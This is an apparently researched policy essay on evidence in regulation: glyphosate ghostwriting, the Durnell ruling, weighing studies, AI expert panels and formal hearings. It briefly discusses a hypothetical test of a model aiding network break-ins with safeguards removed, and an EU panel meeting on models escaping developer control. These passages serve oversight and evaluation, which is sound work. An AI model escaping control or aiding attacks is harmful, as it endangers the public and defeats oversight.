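In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) describes company emails that later cast doubt on who wrote the review. Soon after the review came out, a Monsanto official praised seven employees for three years of work, including writing and "relationship building" with the authors. In 2015 a Monsanto scientist, William Heydens, suggested that the company write another paper and pay outside scientists to "edit & sign their names". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

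Those emails became public in 2017, but the journal did not retract the review until late 2025. By then it was among the most cited 0.1 percent of academic papers on glyphosate, according to Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes in Undark (2025), and most papers citing it did not mention its origins. The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, said the paper had misrepresented who contributed to it and had based its conclusions on cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies. Nestle (2026) reports that he also thought Monsanto might have made undisclosed payments to the authors.

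Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that Monsanto's part "did not rise to the level of authorship", according to Undark (2026). Bayer pointed out that the paper's acknowledgements included thanks to Monsanto staff for scientific support.

In July 2026, 66 scientists and others, some from chemical companies and consultancies, demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that van den Berg identified no scientific flaw. The review had left out some unpublished studies, but these belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and the authors had disclosed the omission. The signatories add that Williams's medical college had investigated the ghostwriting claim and found no support for it. They also object that Kaurov and Oreskes's research was paid for by the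 Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to litigation campaigns against industry.

The signatories' case is stronger on the omitted studies than on independent confirmation. They cite a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, which included those studies and found no evidence that glyphosate caused cancer. But Greim is one of the 66 signatories, and the email about signing names had proposed him as a possible author (Retraction Watch, *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, 2026). Being named in the email does not prove that Greim signed someone else's work. The signatories also cite a 2016 review by four "independent expert panels", which Benbrook lists among the reviews that Monsanto commissioned.

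The EPA may have known about another case for years. In June 2026, *Mother Jones* reported on an internal EPA memo. A summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), says the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten an influential 2013 paper. According to the memo, the EPA never told the public and continued to rely on the paper.

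### How far the EPA's finding depended on them

An EPA spokesman said of the 2000 review that the agency had "never relied on this specific article" and had examined more than 6,000 studies. The New Lede reports that the EPA did cite the review in an assessment. Both statements can be true, since an agency may cite a paper without relying on it. According to Borgert and colleagues, the European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2017 that ghostwriting of the review would not have changed its own assessment.

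The EPA's account is plausible for the 2000 review. The review's cancer conclusions came from Monsanto's studies, and the EPA could examine company studies directly. Dropping the review would not remove any of the 95 company tests for genetic damage from the evidence. The review probably had more influence on doctors, academics and officials who could not see the original studies and took it for an independent opinion of them. Within the EPA, the ghostwritten review probably mattered less than the legal and routine practice of judging a pesticide largely on its makers' own tests.

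The spokesman's denial does not cover the 2013 paper. A review can also influence an agency through its reasoning, for example by giving grounds to dismiss a positive test. Benbrook found dozens of such judgements in the reviews that Monsanto commissioned. If EPA staff adopted that reasoning from a ghostwritten paper, having the original studies would help only if they checked the reasoning themselves. The EPA could settle the question by repeating its assessment without the paper and publishing any changes.

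### The Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court

In June 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the EPA's finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer because the agency had not adequately supported it. The court did not decide that glyphosate causes cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a campaign group's press release, attributes the EPA's defeat partly to its departures from its own guidelines for assessing cancer.

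Scientists in the EPA's research office and on an expert panel the agency had convened had criticised the finding, according to Environmental Health News' *New analysis raises questions about EPA’s classification on glyphosate weed killer*. After the ruling, the EPA withdrew the interim decision that contained the finding but kept its view of the science. Roundup stayed on sale without a cancer warning on its label.

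The next case depended on that label. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. He sued in Missouri in 2019, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him. Monsanto argued that federal pesticide law prevented the claim because the law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

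On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a company must use the EPA-approved label and cannot change it without permission, so a state-law duty to add a cancer warning would conflict with the federal requirement. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the Court did not weigh the cancer evidence or decide whether the EPA was right.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. Jackson argued that the real federal requirement was the continuing ban on misleading or inadequate labels, which Missouri's law matched. Under the statute, registration is no defence to breaking that ban. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) recounts one of her examples, in which the EPA fined Monsanto for inadequate warnings about leaks on a Roundup label that the agency had approved.

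People on both sides read more science into the ruling than it contains. *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell Common Sense Sound Science Prevail at Last* (2026), from the business-side Atlantic Legal Foundation, calls Durnell's earlier victory a scientific "travesty" and quotes the Court's remark that the EPA requires robust evidence about cancer. In Democracy Now!'s *Bayer/Monsanto Wins Roundup Case as Supreme Court Blocks Suit* (2026), the reporter Nate Halverson said that ghostwritten material had made its way into the decision. The Court's description of the EPA's work may have lent the agency's finding some authority, but the Court's legal reasoning would apply equally to an approved label based on a mistake.

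The majority also thought that companies' duty to report new information, the EPA's monitoring and the public's right to petition the agency were enough to deal with new evidence that made an approved label out of date. Yet the public learned about Monsanto's part in the 2000 review through lawsuits, and the ruling removes the main legal argument behind thousands of such suits. It did not end Bayer's existing settlement offer. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) reports that by late November Bayer was completing a $7.25 billion class settlement.

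### The new federal review and the science now

In September 2026 the EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services announced that they would expand the evidence for the EPA's continuing review of glyphosate (Gillam, 2026, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*). On 20 November, three days before the deadline for submissions, scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) posted three draft papers, none of which contained new experiments. One reviewed animal studies, another reviewed studies of people, and the third summarised both.

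The NIEHS scientists found that the animal evidence suggested a link with cancer. They also found an association in people between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and lymph system, but the types of lymphoma differed between studies, so the scientists could not reasonably rule out chance. They concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", while noting that the effects were generally small and that other studies did not always reproduce them.

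The Center for Biological Diversity described the papers as strong support for IARC. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, thought the same papers were consistent with the EPA's earlier reviews. According to the blog, the NIEHS scientists rated two of the six studies on non-Hodgkin lymphoma as high quality, and neither showed an association with glyphosate use. A large rodent study from 2025 found more cancers, but mostly at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which would be 3.75 grams a day for a 75-kilogram adult.

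Who requested a study matters even when the government sponsors it. SEJ's *RFK Jr. Ally Says New Glyphosate Study 'Backs EPA Into A Corner'* (2026) summarises a Politico report that the work was requested by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had argued for years that glyphosate was dangerous, and his former adviser Calley Means. Means said it put the EPA in a corner. This history is a reason to check how the NIEHS scientists chose and graded the studies, just as an agency should with Monsanto's reviews. It does not make the scientists wrong, and their cautious wording suggests that they did not simply write what Kennedy wanted.

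PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) reported that researchers were still divided on 5 December. Most regulators see no convincing evidence of a cancer risk from the traces of glyphosate in food. There is more evidence that glyphosate products can damage DNA, and Benbrook counted 26 positive results among 27 further studies published from February 2015 to December 2018. However, damage to cells in a laboratory does not establish how many people will get cancer. The risk is least settled for people who often handle large amounts of the finished products. In 2019 Benbrook wanted better measurements of their exposure and of how fast the products pass through skin. The EPA has not finished its review.

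### Lessons for AI regulators

AI regulators also have to decide which version of a product to test. A bare AI model is like pure glyphosate. The developer may sell it with software tools that make it more capable and filters that make it safer, so testing the bare model could overstate or understate the danger. They also need to specify whose exposure a finding covers. A chatbot that causes no measurable harm to an average user might still harm someone who talks to it for eight hours a day.

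The ghostwriting shows why a regulator should trace every review back to its data. Suppose a developer submits 12 internal tests, pays for a review of them, and cites an academic article based on that review. All of this evidence still comes from the same 12 tests. The regulator should require a signed statement of who drafted each paper. When it discovers that a statement is false, it should publish how its finding changes when that paper is excluded.

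A regulator also needs the power to demand drafts and emails. Lawsuits over lead, asbestos, tobacco and other products have made internal company documents public (Krimsky 2018), but they may do this less often for products with federal approval. Hjelmaas expects companies to use the Durnell ruling wherever a statute combines approval with a similar limit on state requirements. The three AI bills before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. If Congress later added such a limit, developers could argue that approval protected them from claims over missing warnings.

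Other parts of the glyphosate story would be hard to repeat with AI. Anyone can buy Roundup, so academics could run their own tests and challenge the EPA's conclusion, but outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released. The journal took 25 years to retract the 2000 review, and the paper still mattered because glyphosate was still on sale. Most AI models would be out of use long before a correction that slow.

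## Combining written comments and expert advice

The EPA and IARC reached opposite conclusions about glyphosate partly because they combined the studies differently. A regulator writing a contested AI rule has to turn an even messier mix of company reports, academic papers, letters from the public and its own staff's analysis into a finding it can explain.

### What a comment period brings in

A US agency must consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule and answer the significant points, meaning those that would be a reason to change the rule if they were correct. It doesn't have to treat comments as votes. It can answer ten thousand copies of one letter as a single point, but it might have to rewrite the rule if one engineer shows that a required test cannot detect the danger. Tran and colleagues cite research in which mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final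 rules, and a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

Comments of that kind are expensive to produce. Neff and Goldman (2005), in *Regulatory Parallels to Daubert*, point out that public health and environmental groups can't hire as many scientists as industry can, so they take part only in the largest disputes. The volume of material also burdens the agency. When the EPA tried to ban asbestos, its record ran to 45,000 pages, and it received 13,000 pages of comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced parties gain by submitting more technical material than anyone else can read or answer.

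Researchers have disagreed about how much influence this advantage brings. Early studies found little evidence that business comments had disproportionate influence, but later work with more data found that they did. Counting how often an agency refers to comments won't resolve the disagreement, because agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups and then reject them.

### What commenters cite about AI

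Tran and colleagues studied the evidence people submit to federal agencies about AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets (the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information) at ten agencies. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns, and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. A language model then extracted the citations, and it found 81 to 90 percent of those in a sample the researchers had marked by hand, depending on the type.

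Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. The table compares comments of the same typical length, using the study's statistical model.

| Commenter | Expected citations | Ratio to business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 |
| Business | 4.0 | 1.00 |
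| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses and government sources 2.3 times as often, but they did not cite significantly more research. Companies may be relying on their associations to make formal arguments.

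Much of the research that commenters cited was very new. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9 percent were to preprints, which are papers that had not passed peer review when the commenter cited them. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and some of the others may be too recent to have done so. An agency that ignored preprints would therefore miss much of the AI research that commenters cite.

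Just over half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters made 54.8 percent of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

When businesses cited their own research, 75 of the 117 citations (64.1 percent) were to preprints, compared with 48.6 percent for civil society groups and 38.5 percent for universities. In those 75 cases, the agency was given a company's own study that no journal had reviewed. But 117 is a small number, and Tran and colleagues present the pattern as something to investigate further. Their discussion also says that businesses cite their own research most often, which their figures contradict. Of the research works that universities cited, 40.3 percent were their own, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses.

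The study measures the evidence that commenters supplied, not their influence. Many of the dockets were requests for information or proposals that have not led to a binding rule, so there was no outcome to compare. It also did not examine how commenters used their citations. A company could describe an unpublished test in its own words, or attach a long report without citing it, and the study would count neither. Low citation counts are therefore good evidence that businesses aren't overwhelming agencies with published research, but they reveal little about unpublished data, where developers have their real advantage.

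Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", people who widen the choices open to a policymaker, because these groups cite many kinds of sources. That inference is weak because a group can cite court cases, government reports and scientific papers that all support the same policy, and the data do not record which policies the commenters wanted.

### Weighing studies of different quality

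After the comment period, staff have to combine the studies. *Weight of evidence* is the usual name for a structured judgement that combines studies of differing quality and direction into one finding. Agencies differ in the details, but a careful assessment has five steps:

1. Write down the question and search for every relevant study, including unpublished ones.
2. Rate each study's quality against criteria chosen before anyone looks at the results.
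3. Group the studies that address the same question, such as tests on people or tests on animals.
4. Check whether the results in each group agree and, if they don't, look for a reason.
5. State an overall finding, how sure the agency is, and what evidence would change its mind.

The EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses the toxicity of chemicals, publishes its plan and methods for comment before it drafts a finding. This makes it harder for staff to adjust the criteria to suit a particular answer. The process is also slow. According to EPA's *IRIS Program Outlook* (2025), the programme released its plan for inhaled chloroform in September 2017 and its methods four months later, but did not release the draft until December 2024. In early 2025 the agency had still not set a date for the outside review.

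Combining studies lets a regulator learn from evidence that would not be convincing on its own. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model could help someone attack a power grid, and a certain kind of study is three times as likely to give a positive result if the model has this ability as if it doesn't. One positive study raises the chance to 25 percent, and four independent ones raise it to 90 percent. A regulator that rejected each study in turn, because 25 percent is not proof, would stay at 10 percent. Neff and Goldman describe opponents of regulation challenging the key studies one by one in this way until the total looks inadequate. The calculation works only if the studies are independent.

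Two competent teams can follow every step and still disagree. The lawyer Susan Bodine, a former senior EPA official, gives an example in *"Best available science" and agency decision-making* (2025). EPA and California scientists reviewed the same studies of perchloroethylene, an industrial solvent, to decide how much of it people could safely breathe. They disagreed about which studies were best, and California set a much stricter number. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the choice between the two numbers affected how many buildings needed work to keep the vapour out. The EPA kept the existing clean-up level for a legal reason unrelated to the science. Bodine discloses that a trade association retained her in disputes over other chemicals, but her example doesn't favour either side.

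### An example with three conflicting studies

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model helps beginners break into computer networks, and three studies have each given some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools.

| | Developer | University | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered its plan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model's safeguards | On | On | Off |
| Time allowed | 2 hours | 2 days | 2 days |
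| Succeeded with the model | 4 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 16 of 20 |
| Succeeded without it | 3 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 8 of 20 |
| Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | 2.5 (−10 to 15) | 20 (4 to 36) | 40 (12 to 68) |

The developer would report that its model made no significant difference, and the other two teams would report that it did. Because the three teams asked different questions, a regulator would learn little from counting the studies as two against one, or from pooling all the volunteers to get a difference of 17.5 points.

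The regulator should consider the developer's and the university's studies together, since both tested the model as customers would get it. They conflict less than they appear to. The developer's small study cannot rule out an effect of up to 15 points, and chance alone could explain the gap between the two results. The time limit could also explain it, because two hours may be too short for most beginners to succeed with any tool. The regulator should give the developer credit for registering its plan, but even a well-run test of a two-hour attack provides little evidence about what an attacker could do in a weekend.

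The institute's study shows what might happen if someone removed the safeguards. The samples are too small to show that the safeguards halve the danger, from 40 points to 20. The institute's volunteers also did better without the model than the other study's volunteers did, so they were probably more skilled or faced an easier network.

The regulator could reasonably find that the model probably helps beginners who have a couple of days, that nobody has measured the size of this effect precisely, and that the effect may be larger without safeguards. A two-day version of the developer's test, with more volunteers, would do most to improve this finding. Either of two exclusion rules would have decided the answer before the regulator weighed the evidence. If it had accepted only registered studies of the product as sold, it would have kept only the developer's study and found no significant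 effect. If it had excluded company studies, it would have kept only the two positive ones.

### Questions of science and questions of policy

Even a perfect set of studies would not tell the regulator whether to restrict the model. *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (Wagner, 2003) describes a regulatory decision as alternating between questions that science can answer and questions that need a policy choice. Its example is a limit on a pollutant in drinking water. The table lists the questions from that example beside the equivalent ones for an AI model.

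| Drinking-water limit | AI model that can attack networks | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| How much cancer risk is acceptable, for example one case per million people? | How much added risk of a serious attack is acceptable? | Policy |
| Should all tumours count, or only malignant ones? | Should partial break-ins count, or only complete ones? | Policy, with scientific advice |
| What dose gives tumours to half the mice? | How often does the model succeed on the test network? | Science |
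| How should the agency extrapolate from high doses to low ones? | How should it extrapolate from 50 attempts to a million users? | An assumption, until better data exist |
| How should it extrapolate from mice to people? | How should it extrapolate from a test network to a real one? | An assumption, until better data exist |

Scientists can narrow the choices in the last two rows but usually can't eliminate them. Wagner argues that the overall weighing of evidence isn't strictly science either, because no one can test whether it was right. She worries that agencies can hide a controversial policy choice inside a technical one. If a regulator announces that "the science shows" a model is safe, the public can't tell whether the model never succeeded in testing or officials accepted a 5 percent success rate.

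The person making a decision may not know what value judgments the expert advice contains. In 2008 EPA staff showed the agency's head a scatter plot of studies on lead exposure and children's IQ. Bodine recalls that the results varied widely and that the studies used different methods and age groups. The staff said the weight of the evidence supported a limit of 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, which would keep the loss below two IQ points, and he chose that limit. The recommendation rested on a judgment that a loss of up to two points was tolerable, but neither he nor the public could see that judgment.

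An AI regulator could reduce this problem by requiring staff to list their assumptions and recalculate the finding under the main alternative assumptions. If the model looks safe under every plausible assumption, the policy choice among them hardly matters. If the finding depends on whether partial break-ins count, the agency's head should openly decide whether to count them.

### Choosing the experts

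Agencies often ask a panel of outside scientists to check their reasoning. The choice of members can affect the advice as much as the evidence does, so agencies usually ask candidates to declare their interests. Staff at the EU's food safety agency (EFSA) screen the declarations and decide whether each interest is a conflict, according to the agency's *Trusted science*. Relying on experts to declare everything is risky, however. Neff and Goldman report that a campaign group found that six of the 19 members of a panel reviewing the EPA's work on dioxin, a highly toxic industrial by-product, had undisclosed company funding.

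Strict conflict-of-interest rules are hard to apply in AI because so many specialists have worked for developers or taken their money. A panel without them might be independent but know little about how companies train and test their models. IARC has a sensible compromise for its cancer reviews, which lets experts with conflicts attend and answer questions but not draft the assessment or take part in the final judgement.

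Past positions can bias experts, as money can. An expert who has argued for years that AI is extremely dangerous, or that the danger is a fantasy, may find it hard to change position. Excluding everyone with a known opinion would leave the least informed people, so a panel needs members who disagree and must answer one another in writing.

Panels also tend to hide disagreement. Suppose nine of 12 members think a model is safe enough to release and three think it could help someone make a weapon. "The panel considers the model safe" and "three of 12 members see a serious danger" are both accurate summaries, but they could lead a regulator to opposite decisions. When the possible harm is catastrophic, the minority's reasons may be the most useful part of the report. The agency should ask whether the three know something the others don't, interpret the same test differently, or accept less risk.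 More testing could settle the first two disagreements, but how much risk to accept is a policy question.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel on 1 June 2026 to help it enforce the AI Act. It also appointed a separate Advisory Forum (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), whose 174 members include industry representatives (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). Companies can therefore give advice without sitting among the independent experts. The panel adds knowledge that the AI Office lacks, since only about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

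The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the selection rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

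A past job with a developer does not disqualify anyone from the panel, and at least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Five panelists are current or former members of one Cambridge research centre, according to the University of Cambridge's *CFI members EU scientific panel*, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. People who have worked together may share assumptions that a more varied group would question.

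The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category. Suspicion is a much lower standard than proof, which suits a warning. A majority of the members, at least 31 of the 60, must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to close it or use its powers, such as demanding information or evaluating the model.

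If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The AI Office may refuse. If it agrees, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see the documents. This protects trade secrets, but if the evidence for an alert came from those documents, most of the 31 members voting for it would have to rely on their colleagues' account. The rules do not require the panel to publish minority opinions, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a failed alert had five supporters or 30.

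The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* notes that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risks, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no alert, so the panel appears not to have used its power to issue one.

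### The International AI Safety Report

Other scientists advise many governments at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the second edition of a review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. They summarised the evidence without recommending particular policies, which keeps the scientific and policy questions in Wagner's zigzag fairly separate.

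At a public session on 20 February, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise since the 2025 edition of AI agents that can work on their own for extended periods, and he acknowledged deep uncertainty about the risks, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). A regulator can use the 2026 edition to learn which claims most researchers accept and which they still dispute. It is less useful for decisions about a particular model, and it dates quickly. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after it came out.

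Bengio also sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the United Nations scientific panel on AI, which presented preliminary findings shortly before a meeting in Geneva in July. He is an obvious choice for all three bodies, but if they agree, a regulator should check how far their members and sources overlap before counting that as three independent opinions.

### How review delayed a decision on dioxin

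Extra rounds of comments or expert review can improve a finding, but they can also go on for decades. Dioxins are by-products of burning waste and making some chemicals. Animal studies in the 1970s showed that one of them, TCDD, was the most potent cancer-causing chemical yet tested.

| Year | Step in the EPA's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1985 | The EPA publishes its first full assessment and calls TCDD a "probable human carcinogen" |
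| 1991 | It begins a reassessment |
| 1994–95 | It releases a draft, and its Science Advisory Board reviews it |
| 1997–2000 | Three panels review parts of later drafts |
| 2003 | A new draft calls TCDD "carcinogenic to humans" |
| 2006 | The National Academies publish a review of that draft |
| 2010–11 | The EPA drafts a response to the Academies, and the Science Advisory Board reviews the response |
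| 2012 | The EPA completes the part on effects other than cancer |

Industry had asked the EPA to reassess dioxin, arguing that low doses might not cause cancer. According to Neff and Goldman, the EPA began the reassessment in 1991 partly because of an inaccurate account of a scientific conference. The chlorine industry had paid for the conference and issued a press release announcing a consensus that dioxin was less harmful than people had thought. Participants later protested that they had not agreed to this and had not known who was paying. Industry then criticised successive drafts and asked for more review, although the EPA found more evidence of harm each time it looked.

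Goldman ran the EPA office for toxic substances for part of this period, so she was defending her own agency. Some of the reviewers' questions were also legitimate. The National Academies examined how the EPA had estimated the risk at low doses, and the agency agreed that this needed more work. The EPA also limited dioxin from waste incinerators in the 1990s, before the final assessment was finished.

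Even so, the EPA never published the most important part, the cancer volume. In 2012 it promised to complete that volume "as expeditiously as possible". The *Dioxin Science Plan*, the EPA's list of completed reports, did not include it when last updated in November 2025.

No single round of review was obviously unreasonable, but nobody had to show that the next round could change the decision. Delay also favours whoever benefits from the existing rules. Developers who can sell a model during the review have a reason to ask for more review. If they need approval first, their opponents or competitors have that reason instead. An AI agency could set the number of rounds and the deadline in advance, and limit later rounds to questions that could change its decision. It could also issue a provisional finding while the review continues.

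### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that tells federal agencies to base their decisions on reproducible, transparent science, acknowledge uncertainty and use unbiased peer review. It puts a senior appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations. The case for these principles is strong because hidden data and unregistered methods have misled regulators about drugs and pesticides, and an agency that explains its assumptions is easier to correct.

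Critics worry about who will apply the principles and to which studies. An early test was the EPA's treatment of formaldehyde, a chemical in glues and building materials. In December 2025 the agency proposed to stop using the toxicity values that IRIS had recently completed. Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* reports that the agency cited the order and two advisory committees that had questioned whether the values used the best available science and properly weighed the evidence. The agency presented the change as a return to the highest scientific standards, according to the National Law Review.

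In April 2026 the EPA's deputy administrator told the agency's programme offices to check whether IRIS findings were fit for their purposes and met the new standards. EPA's *Integrated Risk Information System* now encourages outside users to consider doing the same. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, objects in *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* that this removes a barrier between science and policy. IRIS scientists did not write the rules that relied on their findings, whereas programme offices do. The group also calls the formaldehyde reassessment unscientific. The advisory committees' concerns make that charge harder to accept without examining the details, but the objection to having the same offices judge the science and write the rules does not depend on who was right about formaldehyde.

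The dispute resembles earlier ones. Around 2000, Congress passed two measures meant to improve the science behind regulation. One opened up data from federally funded studies, and the other let people petition agencies to correct information. Wagner found no good evidence that agencies had regularly relied on unsound science. She thought the real gap was in policy, because agencies had not said how much evidence should be needed to overturn a cautious assumption. Neff and Goldman cite a count by the nonprofit OMB Watch in which industry filed 72 percent of the petitions.

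For AI, a strict demand for reproducible evidence would exclude much of what is available. Outsiders can't repeat most company tests of unreleased models, and governments keep some of their own tests secret for security reasons. If an agency demanded open data only from people who wanted to restrict a model, most of the evidence of danger would be excluded and the model would stay on sale. If it also demanded open data from a developer claiming that its model was safe, many of those claims would fail too. The agency would then have to decide what to do without good evidence on either side, and the order gives no guidance on that decision.

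## Holding a hearing before an adjudicator

In a formal hearing, witnesses testify under oath before an adjudicator and have to answer their opponents' questions. People who send comments or sit on expert panels can tell a regulator what they think without answering questions from anyone who disagrees. The closest AI examples so far involve vehicles. Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have all come before California regulators.

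### How a US formal hearing works

Suppose Congress required licences for frontier models, and an agency's staff wanted to refuse one because they thought the model could shut down power grids. If the licensing law called for a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would set the main steps. The agency would first send the developer a notice giving the time and place, the law it relied on, and the facts in dispute. The notice would also limit the case, so if it mentioned only power grids, staff couldn't surprise the developer with a new charge about poisons halfway through.

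The agency's staff and the developer would be the parties, and others with a stake, such as a grid operator or a campaign group, could ask to join. An administrative law judge would meet them before the hearing to narrow the issues and set dates for exchanging documents. The Act gives parties no general right to search each other's files, so their access depends on the agency's rules and on whether its statute allows subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents.

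Experts usually submit their main testimony in writing before the hearing so that the other side can prepare. At the hearing, they swear to it and face cross-examination. The Act allows as much cross-examination as is needed for "a full and true disclosure of the facts", but the judge can cut off repetitive questions. Courtroom rules of evidence apply only loosely, so a judge may admit a second-hand account and give it little weight.

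Afterwards each side proposes findings of fact, and the judge writes a decision with reasons. That decision becomes final if nobody appeals and the agency's head doesn't choose to review it. Otherwise the head can decide every question afresh from the record, without having attended the hearing. The justification is that Congress made the head responsible for the agency's policy, and a judge whom the head couldn't overrule would end up making it. But disagreeing with the judge can make the head's decision harder to defend in court. Since *Universal Camera*, a 1951 Supreme Court case, reviewing courts have had to take the judge's findings into account, and these carry the most weight when the case depends on which witness to believe.

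### What questioning can settle

Suppose the developer's expert testifies that the model broke into a test power network in only one of 50 attempts. A lawyer who has the logs can ask whether there were other attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and whether a colleague objected to the summary. These questions have definite answers that the witness probably knows, and a document can expose a false one. Cross-examination works well for finding out what people did, knew and left out, which is often what a regulator most needs to know about a company's study.

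A hearing works badly for deciding how often the model would succeed against a real grid. One expert may think real networks are harder to attack because staff watch them, while another may think they are easier because they run old software. Good questions can make both experts admit that they are assuming the answer. The judge then knows where they disagree but still has to choose an assumption, because nobody has measured the success rate and more testimony can't replace that measurement. The judge may also favour the expert who performs better, since a scientist who keeps saying "I don't know" can sound less reliable than a confident one who is wrong.

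### DDT: two readings of one record

For many years, DDT was the most widely used chemical pesticide in the United States. In early 1971 the EPA cancelled its remaining registrations, and 31 companies that held them demanded a hearing. The Department of Agriculture sided with the companies, while the Environmental Defense Fund joined the EPA's pesticide staff. The hearing lasted from August 1971 to March 1972, according to *DDT Stands Trial Again* (1972), an article in *BioScience*. The parties called 125 witnesses and submitted 365 exhibits, and the transcript ran to more than 9,000 pages.

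On 25 April 1972 the examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended keeping every use of DDT that the Department of Agriculture considered essential. Seven weeks later the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, banned DDT on cotton, which accounted for about 86 percent of domestic use, and on most other crops. His opinion, which the EPA (1972) published in full, shows that he and Sweeney agreed that DDT builds up in the food chain and can harm useful animals, but disagreed about what to conclude from that.

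Several experiments had produced tumours in mice fed large amounts of DDT. Sweeney concluded "as a matter of law" that DDT did not cause cancer. Ruckelshaus pointed out that most of the cancer researchers who testified saw the mouse tumours as a sign that DDT might cause cancer in people. The companies argued that a large enough dose of anything might cause cancer, but in one of the mouse studies only 11 of 120 chemicals had raised the number of tumours. The companies also relied on studies of volunteers and factory workers that had found no harm. Ruckelshaus answered that those studies were too short to detect a disease that takes years to appear. Researchers also could not easily find people without DDT in their bodies for comparison.

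Sweeney found no evidence that directly addressed whether the disputed uses of DDT harmed birds. Ruckelshaus thought the EPA didn't need such evidence. DDT lasts for years and travels far from where farmers spray it, so he was willing to infer that the remaining uses would add to the damage.

They also differed over the burden of proof. Ruckelshaus ruled that EPA staff had to present evidence of risk first, and that the companies then had to persuade him to keep the product on sale. He called the possibility that DDT caused cancer in people "remote and unquantifiable", but he still wanted a clear public benefit to justify the risk, and he saw none because cotton growers had substitutes. The main substitute, methyl parathion, breaks down faster than DDT but is more immediately poisonous. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban until the end of the year, partly so that farmers could learn to handle the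 substitute.

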